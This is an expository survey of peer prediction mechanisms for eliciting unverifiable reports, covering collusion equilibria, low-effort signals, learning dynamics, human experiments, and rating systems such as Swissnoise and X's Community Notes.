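A site that doesn't know which city it is dealing with has to pay the same amount for the same reports. Honest reports from the first city look like swapped reports from the second, and vice versa. So if honesty pays more than swapping in the first city, swapping pays more than honesty in the second. The best the site can do for both cities is a tie. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* proves this for every mechanism that has a truthful equilibrium without knowing the prior. Asking for forecasts doesn't help,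 because guests can swap those too.

The site can break the tie if it has information beyond the votes. The mechanism of Miller and colleagues penalises joint swapping in the first table because the site knows that most stays are good. Even knowing which answer is more common may be enough to recognise swapped votes.

A single guest who swaps "good" and "bad" is easier to catch. If the site knows that guests of the same hotel tend to agree, it can detect the swap because Ana's "good" tends to coincide with Ben's "bad". Zheng and colleagues show that some knowledge of this kind is necessary for any multi-task mechanism that makes honesty strictly best, even one that scores all the tasks together. The site must be able to tell what each of Ana's answers means from how it lines up with other guests' answers.

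Joint relabelling is probably a minor danger in practice. Guests would have to coordinate perfectly and judge their stays as carefully as honest guests do, without earning any more.

### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Designers therefore usually try to make honesty pay more than every other equilibrium except relabelling. Jurca and Faltings' three-peer payments remove the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer, but leave some in which voting at random pays more than honesty. Kong and colleagues' method also makes honesty pay more than random voting, but only when there are two possible answers and the site knows the prior.

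The Disagreement Mechanism, from the same paper as the relabelling proof, needs neither restriction. It requires a vote and a forecast from each of at least six guests. It builds on a 2014 scheme by Radanovic and Faltings that pays for accurate forecasts and fines a guest whose forecast differs from that of a peer who cast the same vote. Honest guests who share a prior avoid the fine, because the same experience leads them to the same forecast. But guests who all vote "good" and forecast 100% "good" also avoid it, and their forecasts are perfectly accurate.

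The Disagreement Mechanism changes the payments in two steps. It splits the guests into two groups and subtracts the other group's average payment from each guest's payment, so that these payments add up to zero. Then it gives each guest a bonus that depends on two other guests, whom it picks at random. If their votes differ, the bonus is the distance between their forecasts, measured as

D(p, q) = Σ (√p(s) − √q(s))²,

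where the sum covers the possible answers s. If their votes are the same, the bonus is −√D.

In the hotel example, guests with different stays forecast 85% and 60% "good", which gives a distance of 0.082. Two honest guests vote differently 24% of the time, so each guest earns an average bonus of about 0.02. If everyone votes "good" with the same forecast, the bonus is zero. No guest can change her own bonus, so it doesn't affect her incentives. But guests who collude lower one another's bonuses.

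The proof covers equilibria in which all guests follow the same strategy. When guests follow different strategies, it holds only approximately, and only in large crowds. It also requires some technical conditions on the prior, including that no signal is merely a more likely version of another.

### When a cheap signal correlates better than judgment

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that all these comparisons leave out an important option. The comparisons cover only agents who report some version of their signal or ignore the item altogether. But students grading an essay can all see its length and formatting at a glance, and could base their grades on those features instead.

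Suppose the booking site asks members whether written reviews are helpful. If members read carefully, their votes are related in the same way as the votes on the well-regarded hotels, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them 0.08 points on average. Now suppose half the reviews are long, and members vote "helpful" for long reviews and "unhelpful" for short ones. Like the guests who voted "good" for every luxury hotel and "bad" for every hostel, they each earn 0.5 points without reading anything.

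When the other members vote by length, no member gains by switching alone to careful reading. If length is unrelated to helpfulness, the careful reader earns nothing on average and has spent time reading. More sophisticated measures of shared information also score voting by length above careful reading. The squared determinant is 0.0625 when members vote by length and 0.0016 when they read, and the mutual information is 0.69 and 0.028 respectively. A guarantee that members can't gain by garbling their careful judgments doesn't prevent this, because length isn't a garbled version of those judgments.

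Gao and colleagues generalize this argument. They consider any mechanism that works without knowledge of how signals are distributed, and any two kinds of signal that it can elicit honestly. Nothing in the mechanism identifies which of the two the site wants. If one pays more, it could be the one that takes less effort to obtain. Even if they pay the same, every agent is better off reporting the low-effort signal because she saves effort. So for every such mechanism, there is some situation in which all agents prefer to report the low-effort signal.

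The proof doesn't show that this always happens. If careful readers agree with one another much more than people who judge by length do, honesty can still earn the highest score. The outcome depends on which group agrees more and how much effort careful reading takes, and the site may not know either.

Their alternative is for the site to check a few of the votes. With probability p, a trusted evaluator also judges the review, and the site scores Ana against that judgment. Otherwise it pays her a fixed amount. What other members do no longer matters to her, so reading carefully is her best choice whenever

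p × (average score for careful votes − average score for cheap votes) ≥ cost of effort.

Suppose the trusted evaluator judges as an honest member would, and the site again uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, at €62.50 per point. When the site checks a vote, a careful one earns €5 on average and one based on length earns nothing. If reading takes effort worth 50 cents, checking 10% of the reviews is enough to cover it.

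In this example, the site would have to check many more reviews if it scored the unchecked ones against peers. If all the other members vote by length, peer scoring rewards Ana for doing the same, and the checks have to outweigh that reward. Members who vote by length earn €31.25 for each unchecked review, while honest members earn €5 per review less the 50 cents of effort. Honesty becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when the site checks about 86% of the reviews. Gao and colleagues prove, for mechanisms from a dozen papers, that under mild conditions adding peer scoring never reduces the number of checks needed to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium.

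Spot-checking works only if careful judgments match the trusted ones better than the low-effort signal does, by enough to justify the effort. Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks and treat the rewards as free, which suits grades and badges better than cash. Spot-checking also requires someone who can make the trusted judgments, which Kong considers impossible for the subjective questions that peer prediction is meant for, such as whether a person likes a restaurant chain.

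Other replies keep the peer comparison but add assumptions. If the site knows about the low-effort signal, it can compare long reviews only with other long ones, just as it can separate luxury hotels from hostels. According to Kong, a later mechanism by Kong and Schoenebeck handles low-effort signals by assuming that more sophisticated agents know what less sophisticated ones believe. De Alfaro and colleagues arrange students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and peer comparisons motivate those below. If the students at the top have good reason to be honest, so do those in the next layer, and so on down, which leaves honesty as the only equilibrium. This scheme requires every student to know which layer she is in.

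Shnayder and colleagues agree that this is a limitation of the usual model. How serious it is depends on whether people actually find these equilibria, which can't be determined from the theorems.

### Thresholds and bonuses

Sites often convert scores into something else, such as a badge for the top quarter of reviewers or a cutoff below which they stop accepting a person's work. A guarantee about average scores may not hold after this conversion.

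Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same two hotels. The site applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule twice, using each hotel once for the gain and once for the deduction, and averages the two results. An honest guest scores +1 about 10.9% of the time, −1 about 2.9% of the time and 0 otherwise. A guest who always votes "good" scores 0 every time. Honest voting has the higher average score, but always voting "good" is safer if the site bans everyone with a negative score.

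Under the Peer Truth Serum, a match on "bad" pays €5. If the site gives a badge to anyone who earns €5 on a hotel, an honest guest has an 8% chance of getting it and a guest who always votes "bad" has a 20% chance.

One fix is to rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the guest's chance of winning a single prize. For one comparison under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest guest would win 54% of the time and a guest who always votes "good" would win 50%. Because a guest can only win or lose, the better strategy is the one with the higher chance of winning, which is also the one with the higher average score. Miller and colleagues had suggested such lotteries for risk-averse agents, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows that they work for anyone who prefers a higher score.

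The lottery makes scores much noisier. The paper measures this by *sensitivity*, which is how fast an agent's average score rises with her effort, divided by the standard deviation of her score. A single lottery for output agreement on 100 hotels cuts sensitivity by a factor of ten. Holding a separate lottery for each of K groups of hotels and averaging the results raises sensitivity by a factor of √K compared with a single lottery. But Correlated Agreement needs two hotels for each comparison, so it allows at most one lottery for every two hotels.

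The *enforced agreement* mechanism in the same paper avoids lotteries when there are two possible answers. The site decides in advance how many votes of each kind it will count. If a guest casts too many votes of one kind, the site flips some of them at random. It then pays for simple matches.

Suppose the site requires eight "good" votes and two "bad" votes on ten hotels, and Ana had nine good stays and one bad one. If she votes honestly, the site flips one of her "good" votes. Her eight remaining "good" votes each match Ben's with probability 85%, her honest "bad" vote with probability 40% and the flipped vote with probability 15%, so she expects 7.35 matches. If she votes "good" for all ten hotels, the site flips two at random and will probably miss the one where she had the bad stay. She expects 6.95 matches. Under ordinary output agreement, the same lie would raise her expected matches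 from 8.05 to 8.25.

Whatever Ana does, exactly eight of her votes count as "good" and two as "bad". By lying, she can only swap votes that are more likely to match for votes that are less likely to match. This lowers her chance of reaching any given number of matches, so honesty is best with any threshold or bonus. The signals need to be self-predicting, which with two answers means positively related. The site can choose any target, even half "good" and half "bad", so it doesn't need to know the prior.

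The flips reduce sensitivity somewhat, because the site overwrites votes that may have been honest. If signals are self-dominating, plain output agreement is more sensitive. In simulations with two answers and 100 questions, enforced agreement was the most sensitive of the mechanisms that have the stochastic dominance guarantee and don't need self-dominating signals, except when each answer's share was within about three percentage points of half. The researchers also simulated 50 workers labelling chemical compounds, with a fixed bonus for scores above a threshold. Enforced agreement with this bonus cost less for the same effort than any mechanism they tested that used payments proportional to scores, and the saving was larger when they aimed for more effort.

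The stochastic dominance guarantee doesn't hold when a question has three or more possible answers. Even with two, it assumes that Ben is honest. If he and Ana both vote "good" for the first eight hotels alphabetically and "bad" for the last two, their votes match on all ten, whatever the hotels are like.

### Learning by trial and error

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, guests still have to get there. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated a large population that gradually shifts towards whatever has been paying well. If x is the share of agents using a strategy, it changes at the rate

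x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

They then measured how many starting mixtures of strategies lead to honesty, and used this as a guide to how robust honesty would be.

The hotel example shows why honest voting might not be robust. Suppose some guests are honest and the rest always vote "good". Under Miller and colleagues' mechanism, once more than about 35% of guests always vote "good", a guest with a bad stay expects to earn more by joining them. Guests then keep switching until everyone votes "good", even if 60% started out honest. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, guests who always vote "good" earn zero on average, and honest guests earn more as long as they are sometimes scored against one another.

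The simulations followed the same pattern. Under output agreement and the mechanism of Miller and colleagues, populations often ended up with everyone giving the same answer. Under Jurca and Faltings' three-peer payments, unanimous votes aren't equilibria, but some populations settled very close to them. With two positively related answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule led to honesty from every starting mixture.

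The researchers repeated this with models fitted to the online-course peer assessments they had used to study Correlated Agreement, starting from 100 random mixtures for each of the 104 questions. Among the mechanisms that were practical with a few graders per assignment, Correlated Agreement led to honesty most reliably. The set-up helped somewhat, because it left out relabelling and broke ties between honesty and other informed strategies in honesty's favour. Those ties matter because Correlated Agreement can reward "poor" and "fair" equally, as an earlier example showed. The researchers also assumed, when fitting the models, that the students' actual grades were honest.

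*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) proves a convergence result for two agents and two answers. In each round, both agents rate a new item. Each gains a point if their votes match and loses one if her vote matches the other's vote from the previous round. Each agent keeps a running total of what she would have earned with each of four strategies: voting honestly, swapping (voting the opposite of what she believes), always voting "good" and always voting "bad". She tends to choose the strategy with the highest total. With probability one, the agents eventually either both stay honest or both keep swapping.

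The strategy of always voting "good" can't build up a lead. It gains a point each time Ben votes "good" but loses that point in the next round, so its total stays between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and swapping add up to zero, so when one falls the other rises. If one agent is honest while the other swaps, both tend to lose points until one switches. Once they use the same strategy, its total tends to grow and they choose it more and more often.

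The guarantees require more than that the agents have "no regret", meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more on average. Feng and colleagues show that for any mechanism that looks back a fixed number of rounds, two agents can satisfy this condition while following a prearranged sequence of votes that ignores their signals. A revised version of the paper also fixes a gap in the original proof by requiring that agents try inferior strategies rarely enough as the difference between the totals grows. Without this requirement, the chance of choosing the common strategy still tends to one, but occasional lapses might never stop.

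The theorem also requires each kind of agreement to be more common than each kind of disagreement. The well-regarded hotels don't meet this condition, because both guests have bad stays 8% of the time, while Ana has a good stay and Ben a bad one 12% of the time. An agent also has to see her peer's votes to keep the four running totals, because she can't always work out from her own payment alone what the other strategies would have earned.

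## Experiments with human participants

The agents in those simulations and proofs learn however the researchers specify. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment with a peer prediction mechanism to see what people do.

They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story in which a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one sweet, and a clown then pays each child according to what all of them claim to have received. The sweet is the player's signal, and the claim is her report.

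Players read in the instructions that the clown couldn't check any claim and that they were free to claim either sweet. After a tutorial and a quiz, groups of three or four played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of one another's past claims. Each player earned $1 plus her average payment per round. For comparison, other players received a fixed payment.

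| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | Payment if all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, more for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's, 5% with everyone honest |
| One peer, same for either match | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% with everyone honest |
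| Three peers, unanimity not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | No honest games |
| Three peers, low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% unanimous, no honest games |
| Fixed | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players honest throughout |

When matching on M&M's paid the most, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to claiming them. The researchers hoped that paying the same for a match on either sweet would leave players unsure which one to settle on. But many groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and players wrote afterwards that they had done so deliberately.

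Paying players for matching reports could have supported honesty here, because each player's own signal was also the most likely signal for another player (the signals were "self-dominating"). If a player had M&M's, the probability that another player had them too was 59%, and for gummy bears it was 66%. But players could earn more by all giving the same report, whatever their signals, than by reporting honestly.

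The four-player games used the repairs that Jurca and Faltings proposed. These stopped nearly all the unanimous claiming, but didn't produce a single honest game. Where unanimity wasn't an equilibrium, more than half of the players claimed nearly at random. A group that did this would earn about $0.81 per round, less than an honest group. Gao and colleagues suggest that players may have been exploring because they couldn't decide what to do with such a complex table.

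### Inferring strategies from claims

A player who receives a gummy bear and claims a gummy bear may be honest, or she may make that claim every time. Gao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to distinguish these cases. The model assumes that each player follows one of a few unobserved strategies and sometimes switches between rounds. A strategy consists of two probabilities, the chance of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the chance of claiming M&M's after receiving a gummy bear. Perfect honesty is (1, 0) and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1).

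The researchers used a computer to find the strategies, starting shares and switching probabilities that made the observed claims most likely. The search was not set up to look for honesty, but under the first payment rule it found a nearly honest strategy at (0.99, 0.04) and another strategy at (1.00, 0.99). The researchers then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies and checked whether the players in a game had reached an equilibrium.

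The model assumes that players switch strategies regardless of what their partners just did, which is unrealistic in a game about coordination. But the researchers got almost the same results from a simpler check, in which they looked for games where every claim fitted an equilibrium for at least the last five rounds or so.

The comparison favored fixed pay because honesty took no effort. Players only had to repeat what they had seen, whereas a hotel guest asked about her stay can save time by not thinking about it. The fixed-pay players also played alone and saw nobody else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of having partners. None of the payment rules subtracted chance agreement to remove the reward for unanimity, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's does.

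### Surveys that promise to reward honesty

Most of the favourable results come from surveys that used the Bayesian Truth Serum. The researchers usually told participants that the scoring formula rewarded truthful answers, without explaining how it worked. They often added that it came from a paper in *Science*.

In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes for online workers judging content. According to Lehmann, workers who heard this kind of description judged more accurately than workers paid by a proper scoring rule. The experiment shows that the description helped, but it does not show that the payments from the Bayesian truth serum did.

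John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed over 2,000 psychologists in 2012 about ten questionable research practices. Some received a link to Prelec's paper and an assurance that the scoring rewarded truthful answers. Because the survey was anonymous, the payments went to charity. This group admitted to slightly more of the practices than a control group, and a later replication found similar results. If psychologists tend to hide such practices, more admissions probably mean more honesty, but the researchers couldn't check this. The survey also asked how many psychologists who had used a practice would admit it. Lehmann points out that this question assumes some of them would lie, while the serum's guarantee assumes that nobody does.

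In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and technical terms they recognised, including some invented ones to detect false claims. People who were told that honesty would earn them money claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people on a flat fee. When the researchers also paid a small amount for each item a person claimed to know, people on the flat fee exaggerated more, but this effect almost disappeared among people promised a reward for honesty.

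In another of their experiments, people who had to give money away donated 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would donate 77%, but only 47% when the serum was used. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in 2010. In their study, 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one, and the serum reduced the hypothetical vote only to 66%. Warning students about the bias in hypothetical answers worked just as well.

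*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest test. The researchers asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times and paid them one cent for each reported "heads". Workers in the serum group were told that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus. Tails made up 43% of the reported flips in the control group and 47% in the serum group. If the coins were fair, the control group reported about 14% of their tails as heads, and the serum group about 6%. Higher pay doesn't explain the difference, because honesty didn't improve in an extra control group that earned as much on average as the serum group.

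The serum's formula can't explain it either. One person's coin flip gives no information about anyone else's, so a worker trying to maximize her expected score should give the same answer whether she flips heads or tails. The workers must have been responding to the announcement.

### Farmers reporting on their neighbours

In *Paying for the Truth*, Roth and Rigol (2016) studied people with more at stake than the coin flippers, who lied for pennies. They asked farmers in India to report on their neighbours, and told them that the reports would help decide who won cash prizes. Without payment for accuracy, farmers lied in favour of their family and friends. Payment made the reports more accurate, and scoring them against other farmers' reports worked about as well as scoring them against later verification.

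One of the peer-based rules was Witkowski and Parkes's robust version of the Bayesian truth serum. Roth and Rigol used a statistical model of the farmers' beliefs to test whether honesty paid best under this rule, and found that it did. Most studies don't test this. The result suggests that the rule's assumptions held well enough in these villages. It doesn't show that farmers could work out the incentive themselves, and Roth and Rigol call the method "mechanically complex".

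Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2016), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked a similar question in Maharashtra, where they wanted to find the small-business owners who would make the best use of a cash grant. In the version published in 2022, small payments for agreeing with the community's consensus helped to counter favouritism, as did having people report in front of others, which requires no formula.

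### Paid for honesty, or told that it pays

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. His main complaint is that most studies don't test the payment rule, because they tell people that honesty will maximise their reward without explaining how. He calls this the "intimidation method". He thinks it does make answers more accurate, but it would work equally well if the researchers paid at random, as long as participants believed the claim. The claim may also be false, since the mechanisms' guarantees depend on conditions that may not hold. If people find out that it is false, they may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

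In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec tested the payment rule itself by telling participants nothing about honesty but showing them their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on. This is some of the best evidence that the Bayesian truth serum's scores can change behaviour.

Frank and colleagues added visible scores to the promise. About 3,000 workers rolled a die five times and earned one cent per point reported. The chi-squared distance between their reports and those expected from a fair die was 387 in the control group, 148 with the promise alone and 101 when workers could also see the current score for each answer. Most of the improvement came from the promise, and the difference between the last two groups wasn't statistically significant. In a third experiment, workers chose their own pay for a quiz. Visible scores changed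 their choices considerably, but nobody knows what the honest choices would have been.

Many of these studies also paid a fixed bonus to the top scorers, such as the top third. As the previous section showed, such a bonus can favor a different strategy from the one with the highest average score. Lehmann notes that this may not matter much in practice, because participants rarely understand the rule.

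The promise doesn't always work. Schoenegger found in one study that it changed the answers to four out of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with Verheyen, using different questions, found no effect. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." Before collecting any data, they fixed their analysis and predicted that the serum would make people admit to more of these views. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 25.0 with ordinary pay but 23.1 with the serum. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no difference (22.9).

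Participants knew that an algorithm would judge them, so they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Neville and Williams also say they may have misjudged some of the questions. For example, their fairly young sample may not have been embarrassed to agree that younger people are more productive at work, so lower agreement might have reflected more careful thought. The study has no record of what people really believed, so it can't settle this. But it does show that researchers can't count on the promise to produce more admissions.

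Explaining the payments in full can also make reports less honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, studied a lottery version of a proper scoring rule, where the experimenters knew the truth and honesty was the best strategy whatever anyone else did. When participants had full information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. Participants were most honest when the researchers withheld the payment numbers. People who see a payment table may misread it, and peer prediction tables are usually harder to read than the one in this study.

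### Rules that people can follow

Lehmann proposes looking for simpler mechanisms. One promising example is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. In 2021, Karger and colleagues tried a version of it with 1,284 online participants on ten forecasting questions. They told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting what a team of highly skilled forecasters would say. These participants were significantly more accurate than people with no incentive, and nearly as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. But they may have treated the skilled forecasters' answers as a stand-in for the truth, and might have behaved differently if their peers had known no more than they did.

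*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) reports the clearest test of a simple rule. In the hotel example, the site would announce that 80% of votes are usually "good". A guest who votes "good" bets that the share will be higher this time, and a guest who votes "bad" bets that it will be lower. On a one-euro bet, each guest wins or loses one cent for every percentage point between the actual share and 80%. After a bad stay, Ana expects 60% of the other guests to vote "good", so she expects to earn 20 cents by voting "bad" and lose 20 cents by voting "good". After a good stay she expects 85%, so voting "good" earns her 5 cents on average. These averages are the same as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but here Ana can see what she is betting on. If everyone votes the same way, the site cancels the bets. Guests still have to start from the same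 expected share as the site, but they don't have to share a full prior.

Baillon and colleagues first tested whether betting makes people work harder. They showed 210 students pairs of virtual boxes filled with yellow and blue balls and asked them to guess which box in each pair was the "actual" one. Before guessing, students could see a ball drawn from the actual box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. One group received £3.25 whatever they did. Another gained 20 pence for each correct guess and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. The peer betting group bet on how many other people would choose each box. The researchers explained the betting rule completely and never suggested that honesty was the best strategy.

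Students in the betting group were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting than students on fixed pay. Paying for correct guesses raised the rate by 23 points, so betting achieved about two thirds of that effect without using the right answers. This is evidence about effort rather than lying, since nobody in the experiment had a reason to lie and most students in all three groups chose the box that their ball pointed to.

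In their other experiment, students in the UK answered true or false to eight statements about breaking Covid-19 guidance, such as standing less than two metres from the next person in a queue. In the betting group, each answer was a bet that it would be more common than in the previous week. These students were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit a breach than students on a flat fee in the first week of betting, and about 8 points more likely in the second. Another group saw the previous week's percentages but received a flat fee, and their answers didn't change significantly, so merely seeing how many others had admitted a breach doesn't explain the result.

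Some of these admissions may have been false. The first week's bets used percentages from an earlier survey without betting, so anyone who guessed that betting would bring out more admissions could profit by answering "true" even if it wasn't. This is less of a concern for the second week, when the percentages came from a group that had also been betting. The difference was clear only when the statements said "at least once", not "at least twice". The researchers focused on the "at least once" version after seeing this pattern, which somewhat weakens the evidence.

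Lehmann considers the box experiment extremely valuable because it tested the rule itself. But he reports that betting made participants in the Covid survey feel they understood it less well, and that a very similar mechanism, the Bayesian market, had no effect on honesty in a separate study.

### What separates the successes from the failures

With repetition, players in the Halloween game became less honest while participants in Weaver and Prelec's survey became more accurate, probably because the two groups received different feedback. The Halloween players could see what their partners had been claiming and look up how much they would earn by joining in. Weaver and Prelec's participants saw only the scores for their own answers, so they learned little about how to coordinate.

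Communication doesn't seem to be necessary for collusion, since the Halloween players colluded without it. In the Indian villages, reporting in front of other people reduced favouritism, presumably because the listeners knew the people being reported on and might object. Strangers who knew nothing about one another's signals would have less reason to discourage lies, and letting them talk would give them more opportunity to agree on which lies to tell.

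Showing players the payoffs can encourage or discourage honesty, depending on which choice looks better. In the three-player Halloween games, players could see that agreeing paid more than honesty was likely to. The four-player games removed that temptation, but this wasn't enough, because the payoff table gave players no obvious reason to be honest. In the box experiment, students who drew a yellow ball could easily see why they should bet on the box with more yellow balls.

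The effect of larger payments is less clear. In the box experiment, the expected bonus for choosing the actual box ranged from about 15 to 25 pence, and students didn't work significantly harder for the larger amounts. Much larger payments might produce more effort, but they would also make collusion more profitable. How much participants give up by being honest probably matters more. The Halloween players lost nothing by being honest, and two thirds of those on fixed pay were, so a payment rule had little to add and could easily do harm. The farmers gave up a chance to help their relatives, and the students who counted zeros gave up time. In both cases, peer-based payments worked better than the alternative.

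Neither betting experiment gave people the same few partners for 20 rounds with a running record of everyone's claims. Under those conditions, group members might learn to take turns being the one person on the losing side of the bet, so that the site wouldn't cancel it.

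## Ratings, reviews and platform votes

Public rating sites also show people what others have reported so far. Their voters choose what to rate, rarely earn anything for it and can often open several accounts. Each of these undermines a condition that peer prediction relies on.

### What changes when votes are public

Ben's vote is useful for scoring Ana's only if it reflects his own stay. If he can see earlier votes, he may follow them instead, which researchers call herding. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who saw early public feedback followed the trend.

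Payments can encourage guests to copy earlier votes. If some hotels have mostly "good" votes so far and others mostly "bad" ones, guests who copy the tally can earn more under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule than honest guests, as could the guests who voted "good" for every luxury hotel and "bad" for every hostel. The site can prevent this copying by hiding each hotel's tally until a guest has voted, but it can't hide what guests read elsewhere.

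When guests choose what to rate, voters may not be typical guests. Suppose everyone with a bad stay votes, but only a quarter of those with a good stay do. At the well-regarded hotels, 80% of stays are good, but only half of the votes are "good". Ana now puts the chance that another voter says "good" at 59% after a good stay and 27% after a bad one. Both numbers are below the 74% cut-off the site calculated for Miller and colleagues' mechanism, so her best vote is "bad" whether her stay was good or bad.

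Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule copes better because its cut-off is the share of "good" among the votes cast, here 50%. But Ana can still skip any hotel where she expects disagreement, so the site gets the fewest votes where it most needs them. Random assignment addresses both problems. The site picks guests at random and asks each about a stay it has chosen, which works as long as most of them reply.

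Payments also have to outweigh voters' other motives. Most sites pay nothing, and a small payment won't change the vote of someone with a political or commercial agenda. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms*, an essay on social platforms, proposes rewarding voters with attention instead, using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to score upvotes and downvotes. The essay assumes that people who stay active online care mainly about attention, and it reports no trial.

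A person with two accounts can be her own peer. *Uncommon answers*, from the blockchain court Kleros, gives an example using the 2013 payment rule of Radanovic and Faltings, which pays a voter who matches a peer 1 divided by the peer's forecast of the share of people who will choose that answer. About a third of honest voters would choose a certain answer. The attacker votes for it from both accounts, and each account forecasts that only 10% of people will choose it. If the site pairs the two accounts, each earns 10, compared with about 3 for an honest match.

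In a crowd of 100, the site would pair a user's two accounts only about once in 99 times. But she could falsely forecast 0.1% and earn 1,000 when it happened. The false forecasts would lower her accuracy score, but the quadratic rule limits that loss, while the prize has no limit. Identity checks help by making a second account harder to get.

### One peer or the whole crowd

Many sites compare each vote with the overall result instead of with one random peer's vote. For example, when Ana and four other guests vote on a hotel, she gets a point if her vote matches the majority of the five.

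| "Good" votes among the other four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana votes "good" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana votes "bad" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the other four split evenly, Ana's own vote decides the majority, so she gets the point either way. After a bad stay at a well-regarded hotel, she puts the chance of an even split at 23%. Voting "bad" then earns the point 51% of the time and voting "good" 71%. With a single random peer, the figures were 40% and 60%. Counting her own vote makes both answers look more accurate, but the honest vote is still 20 percentage points less likely to earn the point.

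The site could leave Ana's vote out of the total that it compares her with. Her second account would still be in there.

Larger crowds work better. If hundreds of guests vote honestly, the luck in individual stays averages out, and the majority will almost certainly vote "good" for a high-quality hotel and "bad" for a low-quality one. The majority vote then serves almost as well as an inspector. After a bad stay, Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that the quality is low, so she now does best to vote "bad". This stops working if the hotel's reputation is too strong. If the prior chance of high quality is 95%, a bad stay raises the chance of low quality only to 24%, and Ana votes "good". It also fails if guests aren't honest, because guests who all vote "good" match the majority every time.

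### The swissnoise polls

In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) report on what they believe was the first public opinion poll to use peer prediction. Their website opened in April 2013 and had more than 200 active users by January 2014. Its questions covered votes, sports and entertainment, and for each question the site randomly assigned users to either a prediction market or peer prediction. Users played with virtual money, and the user with the highest profit each week won a gift card worth 20 Swiss francs.

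The peer prediction half used the Peer Truth Serum, which Garcin and Faltings presented as a lottery. A user bought one ticket for each day she wanted to play and picked an outcome. At midnight the site paired her ticket with another user's and paid her if both users had picked the same outcome. The payment was larger for outcomes that were unlikely according to the current poll.

Users soon exploited this by choosing the less likely outcome on two-outcome questions to get the bigger reward, which made the published probability swing around 50% from day to day. The swings stopped when the site began calculating rewards from the last five days of votes. The weekly prize may have encouraged the gamble, since only the most profitable user won anything. It also led some users to sell everything in the markets on Sunday night to lock in their profits, which made prices swing.

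On 32 events with known outcomes, the outcome that peer prediction rated more likely happened 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the markets. That is a difference of about three events, so the two did about equally well. Three of the questions were about Swiss ballots in November 2013, and voters rejected all three proposals. Both methods got the first result right and the second wrong, and a conventional opinion poll also got the second wrong. Peer prediction did better on the third.

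The result is encouraging because the peer prediction users earned rewards only for agreeing, not for being right about the event. But they could all follow the same news. During the first ballot campaign, their forecast dropped to the level of the conventional poll and then followed its trend, and Garcin and Faltings think the users had seen the poll and adjusted. Users could therefore agree on a sensible forecast without any private information. A booking site can't count on its users being able to do this.

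### How Community Notes scores its raters

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. As Alimohammadi and colleagues describe it, the core of the system models each rating as

rating = μ + h(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × g(note),

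where μ is a constant, h is the rater's general generosity, and f and g place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The product f × g accounts for praise that comes from a shared viewpoint. What remains is i, the note's broader helpfulness, and the note gets the status "Helpful" if i is at least 0.4.

X then uses the status to score the raters. According to a September 2024 copy of Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a rater's score is

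(s − 10h) / t,

where t is the number of her valid ratings and s is how many of them matched the note's final status. Here h counts the notes she rated helpful that other raters had overwhelmingly marked as harassment or abuse. A rating is valid if the note eventually gets a clear status and she rated it before she could have known what that status would be. X ignores her ratings in a second round of scoring if her score is below 0.66. With 14 matches out of 20 she scores 0.70 and passes, but a single harassment penalty would lower her score to 0.20.

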